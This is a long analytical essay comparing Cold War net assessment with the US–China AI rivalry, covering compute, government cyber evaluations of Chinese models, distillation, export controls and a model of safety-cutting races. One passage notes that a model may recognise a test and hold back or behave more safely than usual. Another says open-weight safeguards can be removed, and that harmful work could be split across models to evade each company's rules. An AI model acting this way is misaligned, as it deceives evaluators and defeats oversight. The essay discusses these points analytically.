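Marshall answered worries about arms races differently in 1972, arguing that the usual theories, in which each side's forces closely follow the other's, were either demonstrably false or very doubtful. He wrote that the more serious secret studies showed slow and complicated interactions. If he was right, the security dilemma was weak, but the United States also had little power to steer Soviet spending. He could have replied that the Soviets reacted slowly in general but strongly to bombers, because their air defence service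 was so influential. That is plausible, but the bomber case lacks the detailed evidence needed to support it.

Looking only at spending also misses the effect of fear in a crisis. Soviet air defence missiles could not hit American cities, so a Soviet Union that bought more of them and fewer ICBMs would have been less threatening. But former Soviet officials described to John Hines a fear of an American first strike, which gave commanders a reason to launch early even if they had fewer missiles. Steering a rival's spending towards defensive weapons may therefore reduce the threat its forces pose in peacetime but lead it to make more dangerous decisions in a crisis.

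Before making a move, planners could have tried to find out how the other side would interpret it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Skypek quotes, observed that leaders usually assume their messages "have been received and interpreted as intended". Under the three-step method, planners were supposed to predict what the Soviets would buy in response, but it is at least as important to predict what the Soviets would conclude about American intentions.

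### Whether looking for weaknesses lowers alarm

Defenders of competitive strategies can reply that people who look for a rival's weaknesses tend to find them, and a rival with known weaknesses is less frightening. In a recollection excerpted by Bookmate, Marshall complained that the Pentagon justified its spending by pointing to Soviet spending. American plans therefore responded to "Soviet strengths, expressed as threats", and ignored Soviet weaknesses and constraints.

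His 1972 paper supports this reply. He warned that planners who spent freely on expensive hedges against possible but unlikely developments would soon run out of money for more likely dangers. He recommended Bayesian methods, which weigh possibilities by their probability, because they would produce prudent results instead of excessively conservative ones. This is a direct argument against worst-case planning. It rests on the same assumption of endless rivalry that worries his critics, since a country that expects to compete for decades cannot afford to insure against everything.

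The reply is weaker as a description of what the Pentagon told the public. In 1983 Senator Gary Hart complained that the latest edition of the Pentagon booklet *Soviet Military Power* "focused only on Soviet strengths", according to Papers Past's *U.S. catching up—secretary*. Four years later Weinberger did discuss Soviet weaknesses in public, including less independent aircrews and a long border exposed to attack from many directions, but he used them as a guide to what the United States should buy. To justify the spending itself, he warned Congress of an "ever-growing Soviet military threat" and asked for $303.3 billion, $21.6 billion more than the year before.

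### Desch's critique

Michael Desch made the fullest case against Marshall in his 2014 review of *The Last Warrior* for The National Interest. The book, by Krepinevich and Watts, presents Marshall as someone who saw further ahead than most of the government and challenged an "exaggerated threat" in worst-case assessments of the Warsaw Pact. Desch thought it was more like a saint's life than a history. He pointed out that the office had produced about 25 net assessments and released only one. He also noted that the research centre where both biographers worked reportedly got almost $3 million a year, or 40% of its budget, from the office.

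His first target was counterforce, the strategy of aiming weapons at a rival's nuclear forces. Through Loftus, Marshall saw secret intelligence on the Soviet arsenal in the late 1950s, and it persuaded him that an American strike could destroy most of that arsenal. Desch argues that the same intelligence should have shown him that the missile gap was a myth. Yet Marshall apparently failed to convince the Gaither Committee, an alarmist official panel he advised, and he later helped John F. Kennedy's campaign, which warned of the gap.

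Desch expects too much of the intelligence. Before the satellite photographs of 1961, analysts had almost no evidence on how many ICBMs the Soviets were deploying, and Marshall may not have been free to share what he knew. But the episode weakens the claim that finding an adversary's weaknesses calms people down. Counterforce looked feasible because the Soviet force was small and vulnerable, so a low estimate of Soviet strength led Marshall toward a more aggressive plan, which Soviet leaders had good reason to fear.

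Desch also criticised Marshall's work on the "revolution in military affairs", the theory that new technology, ways of fighting and organisations were together about to transform war. Marshall took the idea from Soviet military writers of the early 1970s. Desch says Marshall put the gloomiest interpretation on their interest, describing it as part of a well-funded Soviet effort "to catch-up, across the board", although this implied that the Soviets were still behind. Desch adds that Marshall's faith in the theory encouraged Donald Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, and he finds it hard to separate that enthusiasm from the failed occupation of Iraq.

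The connection to Iraq is weak. Marshall told a Senate subcommittee in 1995 that technology only makes a military revolution possible and that new concepts and organisations bring it about. Krepinevich and Watts report that he had doubts about the 2003 war plans. But the theory gives critics of net assessment some support. Krepinevich wrote the office's main assessment of the theory in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so the office was preparing for a long-term military competition when the United States had no serious competitor.

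Mahnken gives Marshall far more credit. In a 2003 book review that Skypek quotes, Mahnken described Marshall's role in sponsoring "path-breaking research" on the revolution as quiet but central. In the obituary *Andrew W. Marshall*, Mahnken (2019) praised him as a man who preferred listening to telling others what to think. Neither piece is a rebuttal of Desch, and Marshall's influence on the debate doesn't show that his judgment was good. Mahnken's praise does counter the suggestion that Marshall may have been silent because he had little to contribute.

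Desch was most persuasive when he pointed out a contradiction in Marshall's thinking. Early in his career Marshall had criticised theories in which one side's weapons provoke the other's, but in 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". He had also taught analysts to explain Soviet forces by bureaucratic politics. Desch asked why, if competing ministries had produced those forces, they should be treated as evidence of the worst intentions. Marshall could fairly have answered that a missile is dangerous whoever lobbied for it, but this would justify only taking Soviet capabilities seriously, not assuming an endless contest.

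### China as the hard case

In 1977, Marshall's office identified Northeast Asia as a region of growing strategic importance, and in the mid-1990s it sponsored studies of how Chinese and American leaders differed in their thinking about strategy. In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), written after Pete Hegseth closed the office, Krepinevich recalls that most of Washington then expected China to become a responsible member of the international community. The office concluded instead that China wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, and he says its findings "proved prescient".

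Desch accepted that China had become the main strategic challenge to the United States but thought Marshall deserved less credit for seeing it. Other strategists had reached the same conclusion independently. He also argued that China was simply using cheap methods against a stronger opponent, as weaker powers always have, rather than carrying out the revolution Marshall had foreseen. Ekman's figures fit Desch's description. By the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan, while a single American THAAD missile defence battery cost about $800 million. Desch also thought that the preoccupation with China had led Marshall to ignore terrorism before the attacks of September 2001.

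A more serious criticism is that Americans helped to create the threat by preparing for it. A review reposted by Strategic Study India as *The Last Warrior* (2015) mentions that critics faulted Marshall for treating conflict with China as nearly inevitable. The office also went beyond diagnosis, since RSIS credits it with advocating Air-Sea Battle, a concept for combining American air and naval power that many people saw as aimed at China, and with shaping American efforts to counter China in the Western Pacific. Chinese planners who read about such plans could reasonably have concluded that they needed more missiles.

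The accuracy of the office's forecast cannot settle this dispute. Suppose a powerful Chinese military by 2025 was 80% likely if China's own ambitions drove the buildup, and equally likely if a cycle of mutual fear did. Seeing such a military in 2025 would not favor either explanation, because the forecast was as likely to come true if it was self-fulfilling as if it was perceptive.

The order of events is more informative. If American preparations provoked the build-up, Chinese leaders should have approved the main programs after those preparations began. Ekman dates China's effort to cancel out American advantages to the Gulf War of 1990–91, and especially to the American show of force over Taiwan in 1995–96. The United States announced its "rebalance" toward Asia only in 2012, after a decade focused mostly on Iraq and Afghanistan. So the American response cannot have caused the first two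 decades of China's build-up. But China seems to have been reacting to existing American power. That is also a security dilemma, though Marshall's office did not create it.

Spending offers another test, because a government driven by fear should increase the military's share of the economy after alarming events, whereas one with steady ambitions might let the budget grow as the country gets richer. Over the two decades before 2014, Chinese military spending grew about eightfold after inflation, an average of 11% a year, which was only slightly faster than the economy. That looks more like steady growth than panic. But a twenty-year average could hide a jump after 1996, and a budget total does not show whether the money went to missiles aimed at American bases.

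Both tests favour the view that, at least until about 2012, the office named a threat that was coming anyway. They are much less informative about the years since, when American and Chinese planners have each openly prepared for the other. To judge those years, historians would need Chinese records showing when leaders approved particular weapons and the reasons they gave each other in private, like the papers Vitalii Kataev kept on Soviet missiles. The Pentagon could help sooner by releasing the office's China studies from the 1990s. Readers could then check whether the authors predicted particular Chinese programs, how many of their predictions failed, and whether they ever considered that American restraint might change the outcome.

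## Comparing American and Chinese AI programs

American evaluators can download most of the best Chinese AI models and run them, whereas Cold War analysts could not test-fire a Soviet ICBM. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Outsiders therefore have unusually good evidence of what Chinese models can do, but they know much less about the chips behind the models, about military use, and about what the Chinese government wants from AI.

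### Compute and chips

The clearest American lead is in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. By October, the same four companies' plans, as listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, totaled as much as $740 billion.

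Spending is a poor measure of computing power, and it can understate or overstate the American lead. Export controls force Chinese factories to make advanced chips on older equipment, which ruins more of the chips and raises the cost of the rest. A given sum probably buys less computing power in China, so the spending gap may understate the American lead. But Chan also thinks smuggled chips and computers rented abroad help Chinese companies keep up, and the companies' investment figures may include neither.

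Some comparisons also use unrepresentative companies. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. That ratio overstates the gap between the two countries because it leaves out Alibaba and China's other large technology companies. It is more informative about Zhipu, which has built some of China's strongest models on a small fraction of an American competitor's budget.

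Chip counts need the same care as counts of Soviet divisions. Chan says that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. If, for illustration, each did a third of the work of a current American chip, the 1.25 million would be worth about 420,000 American chips. Chinese factories have also had trouble making advanced chips in volume, so reporting these targets as output would repeat the mistake of the missile gap.

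Chan's firmest chip figure, from the research firm IDC, is that domestic products made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia held 90% or more of that market before 2023. The change shows that China is becoming less dependent on American suppliers, but a country's domestic share can also rise because it imports fewer chips, leaving it with fewer in total.

### Energy and talent

China has the advantage in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. This figure overstates the gain because solar panels and turbines stand idle much of the time. But if the new solar and wind plants run at a fifth of their capacity on average, they will still generate about 760 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 426 terawatt-hours the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

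Chinese AI companies have power but need chips, while American companies can buy chips but worry about connecting them to the grid. China can use its extra power to make up for some of its disadvantage in chips. Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips into systems that perform well but use more power than comparable American ones, which matters less in a country that builds power stations quickly. An assessor would need to compare both chips and power to see this trade-off and to avoid concluding from power alone that China is ahead.

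The evidence on talent is older and poorer. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as many as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022. A count by nationality makes China's own program look stronger than it is, since some of those people work for American companies and universities. Conference papers also exaggerate China's relative strength by undercounting American companies, which have become less willing to publish their best research. Even without these errors, the counts would not show how many people in each country can run a large training project, which is what a planner would need to know.

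### Diffusion and military use

A technology matters economically only through diffusion, its spread into use. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads. This measure favours China because nobody can download the best American models, which customers pay to use over the internet. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the model.

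Counting the text that models process comes closer to measuring use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reported in August that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, compared with half as many on OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Because the market is growing so fast, comparing an August figure with a March one overstates the relative use of open models. Use of Chinese models also includes use by American firms. Airbnb's customer service, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, so some of the benefit of Chinese AI goes to such firms.

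Military use is even harder to compare. Chan's testimony says only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Lists of contracts would not show whether a unit could rely on the software in combat, just as tank counts did not show readiness. Evaluators can at least test how well a model attacks computer networks, but the results could overstate Chinese military power if the armed forces are slow to adopt the models that companies publish, or understate it if the armed forces have better models of their own.

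### Direct tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, it downloaded a model that Z.ai had released on 16 June and ran it on its own servers. Evaluators used nine sets of tasks covering cyber operations, software, science and mathematics. They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

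| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

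CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind. In cyber operations, it matched a model from February 2026. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, ranging from almost none in science and mathematics to huge on PortBench.

The gap is hard to see on easy tests. CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 40% of the time, one rated 400 points higher solves it 87% of the time. But if the weaker model already solves a task 98% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.8% of the time, a difference too small to detect with a test of a few dozen problems.

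PortBench may also show a wider gap because CAISI has never published it, so no company could have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai described its model's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The difference is a good reason to give unpublished tests more weight, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public tests, since PortBench may be harder.

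Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a larger model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

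The other task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

The samples are small, so one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI's earlier report put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. Such errors are much too small to explain the American lead, at least in building attacks.

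Epoch AI compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI (2026) put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

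### Why estimates of the gap differ

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Both of those models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
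| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), and the UK AISI range comes from a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*. The three-month figure is the newest and comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a public American model first reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached it 93 days earlier, on about 1 September.

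Even that figure depends on the day chosen. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after 1 September, and published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after. The gap had reached 93 days by 3 December only because no better open model had come out. If a Chinese company matches the frontier two months late and then releases nothing for six months, the gap grows from two months to eight. It then drops with the next release, and alarming articles tend to appear just afterward.

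Gaps measured in points also change quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new Kimi ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index at its launch. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), reported the firm's forecast that the lead of closed models over open ones would shrink from 12 points to 3. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind again, after American companies had released better models.

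The choice of benchmark matters as much as the date. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set cannot fairly compare models released years apart. Companies also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later the government evaluators found it far behind in cyber operations. Both results can be correct, since a model can be good at office work and bad at breaking into browsers.

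The figures most reassuring for China and most alarming for Americans are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. For example, ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7% apart. If only the difference between ratings has meaning, subtracting 1,000 from both changes nothing about the models, but the resulting ratings of 500 and 460 are 8% apart. Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has led on Epoch AI's index.

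All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold a finished model back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is two months longer than the public one. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the delays are.

Cost per task can narrow the gap or widen it. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If ten attempts cost as much as one by an American model, the same money buys a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. That is close to the best American model's success rate on a single attempt. But a cheap model may need far more text to finish a task, which raises the cost. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, it found that DeepSeek's cost more and performed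 worse.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than in real use. Its score will be too low if it holds back, and too high if it tries harder or behaves more safely than usual. This makes the measured gap between countries wrong only if their models do it to different degrees, which published scores cannot show.

### One race or several

The importance of a gap of a few months depends on what each country is trying to do. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a useful general technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He said they put particular effort into robots. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that the two countries are not in one race.

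Others see a single, high-stakes contest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades, although it finds that their strategies diverge. Anthropic's 2026 paper on the outlook for 2028 holds that a decisive lead is at stake.

The comparison depends mainly on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast once models can do most of the research. A country that reaches that point four months early will make 40 months of progress, at the old pace, before its rival speeds up. A small lead could then become decisive if the rival cannot copy the results and better models quickly turn into military or economic power. If most of the value instead comes from hospitals and factories learning to use AI, which takes years, a four-month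 lead matters little and China's approach may be the better one.

Chan is probably right about current Chinese policy, but the evidence does not show what China would do with more compute. He attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also encourage efficient models and practical uses. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, though more chips would help with either AGI or practical uses.

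As Huawei's production grows, China's use of the new chips will provide a better test. Concentrating them in a few enormous training projects would support the single-race view, while spreading them among companies that sell cheap services would support Chan's. Until then, Americans who assume that China must be racing for AGI because their own companies are would be mirror-imaging. Treating published Chinese plans as permanent would also be a mistake. Soviet nuclear policy changed after Andrei Grechko's time as defence minister, and Chinese priorities could change faster.

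### Who gains from alarm

American AI companies have some reasons to make China look close behind and others to make it look far behind. A close rival helps them argue for faster permits, lighter regulation and tighter controls on chip exports. But Cloutier and colleagues describe how investors fear that open models which are nearly as good and much cheaper will destroy the leading companies' profits, and a comfortable lead would reassure those investors. Anthropic competes directly with Chinese models and so has an interest in how governments see them, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

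Companies that sell chips to China benefit from the opposite argument, that controls are useless or harmful. Chinese companies want to look close to the frontier, as Khrushchev wanted his missile factories to look busy, and state media help them. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Government evaluators are less exposed to these pressures, but CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, so a large American lead is welcome news there. The committee that heard Chan titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", which strongly suggests the answer it expected.

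The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 shows how fast opinion can swing without good evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company few Westerners had heard of, released a reasoning model called R1 that seemed to rival the best American ones. DW (2026) describes how China went from being up to five years behind, by some estimates, to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier when it was released. The older estimates of several years were therefore much too high, but those who thought China had drawn level were also wrong. Cloutier and colleagues add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that R1's score was a poor guide to its usefulness.

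In 2025, the government had better evidence almost immediately. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. During the missile gap, Washington had to wait about four years for comparable evidence, satellite photographs of the likely launch sites.

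The response to Kimi K3 was better. On 20 July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". Three days later, the American and British evaluators published results showing a clear American lead in the tasks they had tested.

That lead could encourage complacency, because some dangers do not depend on who is ahead. Military power may be relative, as Marshall argued, but a criminal with a capable model needs only to beat a badly defended company, and Kimi K3 has already completed an attack on a simulated one. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempt, and anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. For this kind of misuse, an American lead of four or six months is only a rough estimate of how long defenders have before criminals can download a model as capable as today's best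 American ones. A net comparison is the wrong way to set that deadline, though the tests behind it are useful.

### A sample comparison

A one-page American assessment for December 2026, organised by Marshall's four questions and leaving out remedies as he wished, might read as follows.

American companies have better public models and far more compute than Chinese ones, but their lead is short. China may also be better placed to build AI into machines and to supply cheap models to the rest of the world. The United States has weaknesses of its own, especially slow grid connections and a shortage of strong open models.

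Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones. About five months is a reasonable central figure for general ability. A cautious planner should use three months and say that this is the cautious figure, but should not then shorten it further to allow for smuggled chips or hidden models. The gap is wider in building cyberattacks. The balance in military use of AI is unknown, and planners should not infer it from the gap between models.

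In cyber tasks, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, though UK AISI (2026) cautions that the narrowing does not predict whether open models will match the latest American advances. Evidence since then has been mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of the frontier at its release, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may be up to nine months. China's dependence on foreign chips is falling, which will make the American lead in compute harder to keep over the next decade.

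Chinese engineers have learned to do more with less compute, partly because they had to. Their companies also publish their models, which speeds adoption, and some have trained them on the outputs of American models. How much each of these contributes to China's progress is the biggest uncertainty in the assessment. If most of the progress is home-grown, it will probably continue whatever American companies do to protect their models. If most of it is borrowed, China can follow closely but will find it hard to take the lead. Two observations in 2027 would help to separate these explanations: how Chinese models score on new unpublished tests, and whether they keep improving when access to American models gets harder.

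## How AI programs affect each other

Chinese companies that learn from American models get some help from every American advance, so a list of each program's strengths makes the two look more separate than they are. A net assessor has to work out how each program changes the other, and whether knowing more about its rival makes a government safer.

### Distillation and open weights

A company distils a rival's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million. SCSP, a Washington group that studies technology competition, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of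 US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified these counts. DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, though it may have taken more from other American companies.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of those companies' model development. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

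The agencies' public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the core. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. The agencies also get some details wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model for anyone to use.

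Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese companies have made real innovations. DeepSeek, for example, designed a way for a model to handle long texts with less computation, which Z.ai then adopted. Chan is probably right that copying cannot explain all of the companies' progress, but it could still save a company months.

Copying also changes what the leader gains by hurrying. If a Chinese company makes all its progress by distillation and needs five months to catch up with each new American model, it will stay five months behind however fast the Americans go. Faster American progress widens the gap in ability during those five months, but American companies can lengthen the lead only by making copying slower.

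The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. They also report that distillers already check answers for signs of such countermeasures. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures of its own if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

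Open weights spread progress in both directions, because Americans can study and build on the models that Chinese companies publish. They also spread risk. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a developer can leave refusals out of the training data. As Chan points out, someone planning harm could also divide the work among American and Chinese models to get around each company's rules, which would make careful American safeguards less effective.

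### Theft and export controls

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, but would still need chips to run it and skilled people to build the next one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. This provision shows that Congress is concerned about theft, but it is not evidence of how often theft happens.

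Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite an estimate that spying gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two sooner. A theft that saved China even six months in AI could erase the current American lead, at least until the next American model.

Export controls slow a rival but also give it a reason to replace what it can no longer buy. Chan identifies two sets of American controls that pushed Chinese leaders toward self-sufficiency. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and more of the tools for making them. Chinese chipmakers now aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two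 years.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because in 2014 China had already set a goal of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Nobody has measured how much of the response the American action caused, as with American bombers and Soviet air defence.

Whether export controls are worthwhile depends partly on when AI will matter most. Suppose China's computing power would start at 100 units and grow by 30% a year if it could import freely. Under controls, it would start at 40 units but grow by 60% a year, because the controls encourage domestic industry. China would then have less computing power than it would without controls for about four and a half years, and more after that. Someone who expects the decisive period to come within three years would favour these controls, while someone who expects it in ten might not.

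### Cuts in safety work

A developer that fears being overtaken can move faster by testing less. The Pentagon came close to recommending this in its AI strategy of January 2026, which described moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Alignment means how reliably a system does what people intend.

In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's audit agency, found workforce problems in the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Rivalry with China may not be the cause of the shortage. Pete Hegseth also cut the staff of the office that oversees the testing of ordinary weapons, so he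 may dislike internal oversight in general. The strategy is better evidence of the rivalry's effect, because it explicitly puts speed ahead of caution.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead developers to cut safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

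A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses that value, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

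If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 0.9 can choose full safety and still win. The laggard could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but that would cause a disaster at least 90% of the time. The laggard does better by losing, which it values at 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know nobody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

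| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, because each thinks it has an even chance of winning and would bear the extra risk itself if it did. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing both can still be safer than knowing only one's own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when teams know both capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own.

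A net assessor usually has to correct a wrong belief rather than supply missing information. The model does not include wrong beliefs, but its arithmetic shows why the direction of the error matters. If enmity is again 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.9 but thinks its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety to 0.125 and runs an 87.5% chance of disaster in a race it could have won safely. Correcting its overestimate of the rival removes the danger.

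Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 but thinks its lead is 0.9. It chooses full safety. A laggard that knows the truth can choose a safety level just under 0.9 and win, with about a 10% chance of disaster. If the leader had known the truth, the chance of disaster would have been 87.5%. The mistaken leader even does slightly better by its own values, because losing has an expected value of 0.18 and winning would have had an expected value of 0.125. Few governments would agree to lose in exchange for a lower chance of disaster, and an adviser who withheld the truth to bring about that outcome would deserve to be dismissed.

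### Adding luck

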